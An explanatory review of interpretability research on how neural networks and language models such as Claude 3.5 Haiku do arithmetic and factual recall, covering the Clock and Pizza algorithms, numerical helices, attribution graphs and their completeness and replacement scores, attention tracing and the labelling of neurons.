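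A change in the network's design can lead to a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the name "Clock" and compared it with one they called "Pizza". The Clock has to multiply information about a by information about b, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that they no longer varied with the input, the network averaged the two points instead. The midpoint between them is

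cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies in the direction of half the sum, or exactly opposite. Either way, doubling its angle gives the sum. Neurons can do this roughly by taking absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. Doubling gives 30°, which is one o'clock again. The shortcut with absolute values gives about 27°, which is still nearest to one o'clock. The Pizza's score for a candidate c is

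|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is only 0.26 for 10 + 3, and it is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. On the clock face, 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 have different answers but the same midpoint, at the centre, so a single Pizza circle cannot tell them apart.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify which algorithm networks use to add modulo 59. One of their measures, "gradient symmetricity", captures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way. Another, "distance irrelevance", is near 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between the inputs, and near 1 if that difference hardly matters.

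| Measure | Network with constant attention (Pizza) | Network with ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. Extra circles help because each one is weak on different pairs of inputs.

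The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs of a single circle in the Pizza network. The Clock formula explained 75%, which might have looked like decent support if nobody had thought of the Pizza formula. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the waves that describe one algorithm similarly explain 81% of the variation in artificial data generated from the other. A good fit therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network uses unless researchers also test the rival.

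Neither algorithm covers most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met their strict test for circular representations, and the figure was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also points out that they confirmed the Pizza algorithm's angle-doubling step by checking the neurons' output for every possible input, without working out how the neurons produce it.

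### The search for one algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one method, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. If networks trained on the same sums can instead learn unrelated algorithms, researchers may have to explain every network from scratch.

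One explanation of how networks do modular addition uses the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group, and only one number belongs to both groups. A neuron can pick out such a group with a wave. In addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same height for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6.

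A prime modulus such as 67 has no exact groups of this kind, but the same wave still reaches similar heights for certain sets of numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. In their account, a network uses a few frequencies, each of which picks out an approximate coset containing the answer, and gives the highest score to the number that fits them all. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for the answer to outscore the other numbers comfortably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern. In many of them, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy, although the later layers of transformers (networks with attention) needed more complicated waves. They do not know why networks with more layers, or with learned representations of the inputs, use only a handful of frequencies, while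 simpler networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers.

This description covers more networks than the Pizza formula but predicts less about each one. Someone who knows only that a network combines approximate groups could not predict which sums it will get wrong when a researcher removes all but one circle.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock does not arise naturally. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were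 again nearly indistinguishable. A different design that feeds the two numbers in side by side kept both positions separate and produced a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the two shapes as members of one family.

The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at what enters the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by a pattern in the final scores. Even if the inputs to the neurons have the same shape in two networks, the final scores can still differ in distance irrelevance, as the values of 0.17 and 0.85 show. All the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, which rules out the Pizza by Zhong and colleagues' criterion. This doesn't establish the Clock, because the torus design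 also produces scores that hardly depend on the difference between the inputs.

Other recent papers describe the same computation differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats it as a majority vote among waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights in some networks are closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to the smooth waves in the formulas. It also describes idealised networks built using only the positions of those waves. These got 95.8% of sums right, even when the original networks, which were trained on many wrong answers, got only 0.4% right. The idealised networks capture structure that is present in the originals, but they don't accurately describe what the originals do.

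### Rules and rotations in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, without being designed for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, focusing on Llama3-8B. They found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the layers of neurons, with a faithfulness of 0.96 on sums the model gets right. The heads bring the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5%, were needed for high faithfulness.

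Many of these neurons follow rules that a person can recognise. For example, one is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, so it slightly raises the score of 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers in the problem falls in a certain range, and they prepare information for later layers. No single rule identifies the answer, but several rules at once raise the score of the right number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise each sum.

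They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron qualified if the overlap between the sums that activated it most and the sums that fitted the rule met a threshold of 0.6, so the label may miss much of what an individual neuron does.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a newer Llama. They first examined how a model represents a number, and found that a line and four circles describe the representation well. The position on the line grows with the number. The positions on the four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively, so the first circle separates odd from even numbers and the third tracks the last digit. They call the whole structure a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle.

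To check that the models use this helix, the researchers ran a model on a sum with one number changed. They then replaced the model's activity at that number with the helix version of the original number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. For comparison, they did the same with the model's real activity on the original number, and with a general-purpose summary of that activity with as many dimensions as the helix but no assumed shape.

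| Task for a number a | Real activity | General-purpose summary | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Remainder when a is divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect and does better than the general-purpose summary. On the last three tasks it does worse than the summary, so the models must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The failure on x − a = 0 is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat a.

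Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers convert this into an answer. The main evidence from all three models is that the helix for a + b appears at the last position and accounts for much of the effect there. This shows the result of the calculation but not the method, because the Pizza method also produces a point at the angle of a + b, and a large enough set of rules could too. The evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rotate them as the Clock does.

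### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, followed one sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. For "36+59=", the graph shows several calculations running in parallel:

1. Along one path, features detect that the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. They activate a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It activates features for a sum ending in 5.
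2. Along other paths, features respond to the approximate size of the numbers. One stands for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and it leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
3. Features in the last layers combine the two results. Among numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The model needs the table entries as an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of numbers, because a feature cannot detect a particular total in one step. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The weighted inputs for these two sums add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers are involved. If the first two both pass the threshold, at least one of the others must pass it too, even though neither equals 5.

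Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features, setting their activity to the negative of its normal value.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The answer becomes 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The answer becomes 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens and the last-digit path continues |
| Table entry for 6 and 9 | The model's predictions spread over a range of 5 |
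| Sum ends in 95 | The predictions spread over a wider range |

These results support the claim that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the last-digit features left most of the size path intact, and the answer stayed in the nineties. When the researchers suppressed the 6, the answer ended in 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. If that explanation were right, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. A random last digit would fit this explanation about one time in ten, so one success and one failure give it little support.

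Even the 98 does not follow from the simplest version of the account, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the leading 9 to other signals about size, which the three-step summary omits. Also, setting a feature to a negative value does not specify another final digit, so the account does not clearly predict which digit should replace the 5.

A better test is to swap one table entry for another, because the swap should produce a particular answer. The same team found the entry for 6 and 9 active in a journal citation, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 and the relevant sum was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. The model explained that it had added 36 and 59 by adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school, but the graph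 contains no such procedure.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the same calculation in different terms. On the helix's ten-step circle, each step is 36°, so the last digits of 36 and 59 put them at 216° and 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° once a full turn is subtracted, the position for numbers ending in 5. The table entry for 6 and 9 gives the same result, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would describe that neuron with a rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would use waves.

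Ameisen and colleagues found features like Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and they also regard the separate paths as rougher and finer versions of the calculations on the circles. But some important features stand for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and these don't repeat at regular intervals, so the helix account leaves them out. A list of rules can include them. The helix account, however, explains why so many of the rules concern last digits or odd and even numbers, which a list does not.

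*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. The model adds the numbers in base 10, using waves, and then converts the total to the right cycle. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to 2, for February. It does not use a Clock with 12 positions, although that would be enough for months and small networks learn circles of this kind. The study isolated 28 neurons that contribute to waves of particular lengths, so in this case researchers can describe the mechanism both neuron by neuron and as waves. The study covers only one model and three types of cycle.

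The accounts still conflict over whether the model has a general method. If its rules cover every last digit and every range of sizes, they do the same job as the Clock, and choosing between the descriptions is mostly a matter of convenience. If the rules have gaps, the model should fail on particular kinds of sums, and the Clock doesn't obviously explain why. The models do fail on some sums, and GPT-J adds two numbers below 100 correctly only 80.5% of the time. But both teams ran their main patching experiments on sums that the models got right, where the accounts are hardest to tell apart. A more decisive test would use each account to predict in advance which sums a model gets wrong, and then how the answer changes when a researcher moves a number one step around a single circle.

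*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a related task. It sets out several candidate explanations in advance, including the correct rule for comparing quantities, then measures how well each one predicts a model's answers and matches the effects of interventions inside the model. The evidence favoured heuristics.

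Models may differ in how they represent numbers for addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the way text is split into tokens affects what they learn. When an answer takes up several tokens, the model has to work out each one modulo 1,000, and it develops circular representations of numbers. When the whole answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation appears depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose sums whose answers fit in a single token, so the helix they found in three models may be less common in others.

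## Graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation: what is lost in making them readable

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 comes from a general method that Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues described the method and tested it, largely on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku on arithmetic, poetry, medical questions and other tasks. The method reduces the model's activity on one prompt to a diagram with a handful of labelled boxes, and loses information in the process.

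### How to draw an attribution graph

Neurons work poorly as the boxes in such a diagram because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The method therefore begins by replacing the neurons with units that are easier to interpret.

1. The researchers build a replacement model. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's layers of neurons using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
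2. They freeze attention. For the chosen prompt, they record how much weight each attention head gives each earlier word, and treat these weights as fixed numbers. They also fix the divisor in the normalisation steps. One feature's effect on another is then its activation multiplied by a constant, and a feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it.
3. They add error nodes, because the transcoder's imitation is imperfect. At every layer and token, an error node supplies the difference between what the neurons produced and what the features produced. Error nodes have no inputs and no readable meaning.
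4. They prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.
5. They group features into supernodes by hand. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers read texts that activate each feature, label it, and merge features that do the same job on this prompt. When the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. All that mattered was that the word starts with D, so the three became one box.

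The graph's output matches the model's exactly on the chosen prompt because the error nodes contain whatever the features missed. Without error nodes, the best replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with it on the next token only half the time, on prompts that the model got right without being very confident. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to an approximation that matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

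### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised, or by identifying the state and then its capital. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin".

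Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in Haiku itself by suppressing groups of features, as in the addition experiments. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, found "California" features, and used those in a swap.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken, and "Texas" features hardly change |
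| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside Haiku changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate "Texas" step, because the swap would not have this effect if Haiku had only memorised "Austin" as the answer. Swaps that replaced Texas with a place that is not a US state needed a stronger intervention.

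The same graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which bypass the two-step route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues accept that this shortcut coexists with two-step reasoning, though their account concentrates on the two-step reasoning. Someone who knew only that account would expect Haiku to have no preference for Austin over Sacramento once the "Texas" features were removed, but the shortcut should leave it with some preference. The swap shows that "California" features can outweigh the shortcut when they are strong enough, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes on an ordinary run.

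The simplified account leaves out other parts too. "Texas" features raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin", which biologists would call a feedforward loop. Another feature late in the model lowers the score of "Austin" when that is the likely next word, much as the negative heads in GPT-2 do with names. Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding, and write that "there is almost always more to the mechanism than the narratives we use".

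### Two scores for a graph

To measure how much of a graph is readable, Ameisen and colleagues first work out how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The results go into a matrix A, whose entry for target v and source u is the share of v's input that comes from u. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

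B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out the two scores built on B. Every path into the output starts at either a word of the prompt or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at words:

replacement score = sum of B(t, e) over all words e

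where t is the output. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If f(v) is the share of node v's input that does not come from error nodes, then

completeness score = sum of B(t, v) × f(v), divided by the sum of B(t, v)

Both sums run over the features and the output, and the output counts with a weight of 1.

A toy version of the Dallas graph, with invented numbers, shows the difference. A single error node stands in for all of them.

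| Node | Where its input comes from | Influence on the output | Share not from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 0.6 "say Austin", 0.2 "Texas", 0.1 the word "Dallas", 0.1 error | 1 | 0.9 |
| "Say Austin" | 0.5 "Texas", 0.3 the word "capital", 0.2 error | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "Texas" | 0.8 the word "Dallas", 0.2 error | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The word "Dallas" reaches the output along three paths. The direct path contributes 0.1, the path through "Texas" contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the path through "Texas" and "say Austin" contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, totaling 0.5. "Capital" contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the error node contributes the remaining 0.32. The replacement score is therefore 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.85.

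The completeness score is higher because it counts every readable input, even if the path behind that input soon runs into an error node. The replacement score counts only paths that stay readable all the way back to the prompt, so it is the better measure for tracing an answer to its origin. If each step keeps 80% of its input readable, two steps keep 64% and four keep 41%. For a prompt about interviews with patent examiners that ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph with the cross-layer transcoder that scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph drawn with a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

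A graph can have a high completeness score and still fail Wang and colleagues' test of completeness, which compares a circuit with the model after removing parts from both. Computing the score doesn't involve removing anything, so a graph can score 1 even if it omits a backup component that is inactive on the prompt and therefore has no influence on the output. The scores also count connections that oppose the answer the same way as connections that support it, and they don't depend on whether the features' labels are right.

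### The price of a smaller diagram

When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error. Removing "Texas" from the toy graph would therefore lower the completeness score from 0.85 to 0.55 and the replacement score from 0.68 to 0.28. The researchers pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to four sizes, apparently using the 18-layer model. Each size corresponds to a threshold, which is the share of total influence that the remaining nodes account for.

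| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17, or about 0.001 per node removed. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by another 0.12, more than four times as much per node. Ameisen and colleagues describe their default as an arbitrary choice that balances detail against a manageable size. With that default, 30% of the input to the important nodes on this prompt comes from something the graph does not show or cannot explain.

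The table does not cover the diagrams that most readers see, which show only some of the remaining nodes, merged into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull. A diagram of an addition problem, for example, omits the features that detect that the prompt is about maths. This is a sensible way to direct a reader's attention, but it leaves the simplest version of the explanation without a measure of what is missing.

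Grouping also depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that no method could produce all the groups they needed, so they leave readers to decide whether the groups make sense. However, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Two later projects, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *ADAG* (2026), automate the grouping, and *ADAG* also writes a description of each group. *ADAG*'s experiments use the model's own neurons, so they don't require training a transcoder, but neurons are harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability, even when the researchers ignored weak neuron activity.

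### How well the graphs predict experiments

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's had an error of 21.7%, despite having three times as many features. These errors measure how much of the model's activity the features fail to reproduce, but a transcoder could reproduce all of it and still compute it through different steps than the model does.

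To look for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed in the real model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features influence which others.

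A harder test is to make the same change in the graph's version of the model and in the real model, then compare the downstream effects. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the error in the predicted response was already about 0.4 on a normalised scale. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, where the predicted size of the response was less accurate than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the real model would rescale its activity after a change. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so adding features to reduce the reconstruction error does not necessarily bring the graph closer to the model's mechanism.

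The Dallas experiments could succeed despite these results because they were a less strict test of the graph. The researchers changed whole groups of features and checked whether other groups became more or less active. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically also picked the range of layers where the effect was largest. The technique holds the neuron layers' output fixed within that range, so the direct effects the graph predicts there are almost bound to appear. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answer. A change in the answer to "Sacramento" is better evidence for the Texas step than a drop in the "say Austin" features would be. Many interventions also worked only when features were set to unnaturally strong values, which suggests that those features capture only part of the mechanism.

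Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter but can also make them less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapses this path into features in the first layer. It is much easier to read, but it doesn't show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the longer graph does. If the model works that way, the short graph misrepresents it. Zhuo and colleagues report a related effect in a transcoder for Qwen3-8B, an open model. The last of its 36 layers has fewer than one active feature per token on average, because features from earlier layers already reproduce part of that layer's output. A graph drawn from such a transcoder may place a step earlier than the model performs it.

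### Steps that never appear

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Frozen attention accounts for some of the failures. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which is correct but explains very little, because it leaves out why attention heads picked out that word. They probably did so because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much simpler models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards.

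The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answered B. According to the graph, it did so because the letter B appeared in the question, but the graph does not show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues searched further and found three features that respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial. Neither of the two scores would have reflected the gap, because both count a connection that runs through frozen attention as fully explained.

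Graphs also omit features whose inactivity matters. When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Since a graph normally lists only active features, the Jordan graph would not show this suppression. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts.

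They then activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named a sport apparently at random. The same mechanism helps explain a mistake Haiku made without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. The account is still incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt should have produced an apology but did not.

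Comparing prompts works only if a researcher already suspects what is missing, and there are tens of millions of inactive transcoder features to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for those that would become active after a single ablation. Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads in GPT-2 in a similar way.

Error nodes can also hide the decisive step. Haiku refused a request to write a program that searches for passwords, even though the user had scrambled the spelling and capitalisation. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request. This did not surprise them, because the text looked very different from the transcoder's training data.

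### Explaining why a head attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. Before a head settles its weights, it computes a score for each earlier word by multiplying the activity at that word with the activity at the current one. If features make up the activity at both places, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

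score = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ, plus terms for bias and error

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current word, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier word, and wᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. The largest terms show what the head was matching. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. To do this, they replace the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a layer's activity using a few features from a large dictionary. As a result, connections through the neuron layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

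In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads copies the information "the last word was Aunt" onto the first "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which leads them to "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required altering 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention of the other heads was frozen, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as in GPT-2.

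For the multiple-choice question, certain attention heads favoured words with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the text called for a choice. Moving that feature to another option changed Haiku's answer. But error nodes obscured most of the earlier step, in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

The extended graphs also revealed a mechanism that the researchers had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others attend to it if the colour does not fit. Haiku seems to use these heads instead of recalling the colour of bananas and then comparing it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

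This method can also produce too many feature pairs to read. A hundred active features at each of two words make 10,000 pairs for every head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for a few readable dimensions along which the two words have to match. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for seeing what a head does across many texts. How much a head attends to one word also depends on the scores of the other words, so a full explanation has to cover the words it passed over. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those words' scores but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

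Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its attention heads connect far fewer words. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind a graph's connections then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of words and 3.4 times fewer heads. In one example, five heads did what had taken more than 40. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

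### Graphs of open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders have had to try the method on other models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that draws attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations, describes results on small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and on GPT-2. The graphs generally made sense and reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were unreadable or missing. In many other cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

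The same researchers describe a graph as an "execution trace". A graph can show how a model reached "Austin" on one prompt, but not how the model stores capitals in general. It can also split a regular structure into separate pieces, which may be why graphs of addition contain entries from a table and no helix. A general account would have to combine graphs from many prompts, and the researchers list automating this as future work.

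One of their experiments shows that better imitation does not guarantee a more readable graph. They gave a set of GPT-2 transcoders further training to match the model's final predictions. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Zhuo and colleagues had more success by limiting the transcoder's active features differently. The usual training method penalizes active features. Theirs allows exactly 360 per token and lets the transcoder distribute them among the layers, so the middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce, get more. They compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, using 100 prompts that the model completed correctly.

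| Recipe | Active features per token | Activity left unexplained | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on active features | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Fixed total shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The new recipe uses fewer features and does better on every measure. But a replacement score of 0.617 means that 38% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes, even before anyone prunes the graph or groups its features.

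## What a single neuron or feature does: short labels and what they miss

An attribution graph is only as reliable as the labels on its boxes, and its scores do not measure whether those labels are accurate. Explanations built from neurons have the same weakness. A label is often two or three words long, but the neuron or feature it describes may respond, at least weakly, to millions of texts. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much such labels leave out. In late 2026, several argued that the field had drawn the wrong lesson from its early failures.

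### How a neuron or feature gets its label

To label a neuron or feature, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, record how active the neuron or feature is at each token, and read the passages where it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues also read passages where a feature is only moderately or weakly active, and check which output tokens it promotes and which other features it connects to. They found it easiest to label features near the input, which respond to particular words, and features near the output, which make the model produce particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

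In 2023, OpenAI tried to automate the whole process. One model read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a description of the neuron. A model then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

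A label can fit a neuron's strongest activations and miss the rest because researchers choose the examples that activate it most. If a neuron is active on 100,000 words and a researcher reads the top 20, those 20 will tend to resemble one another, since only a very good match activates the neuron that strongly. The researcher learns little from them about what activates it the other 99,980 times.

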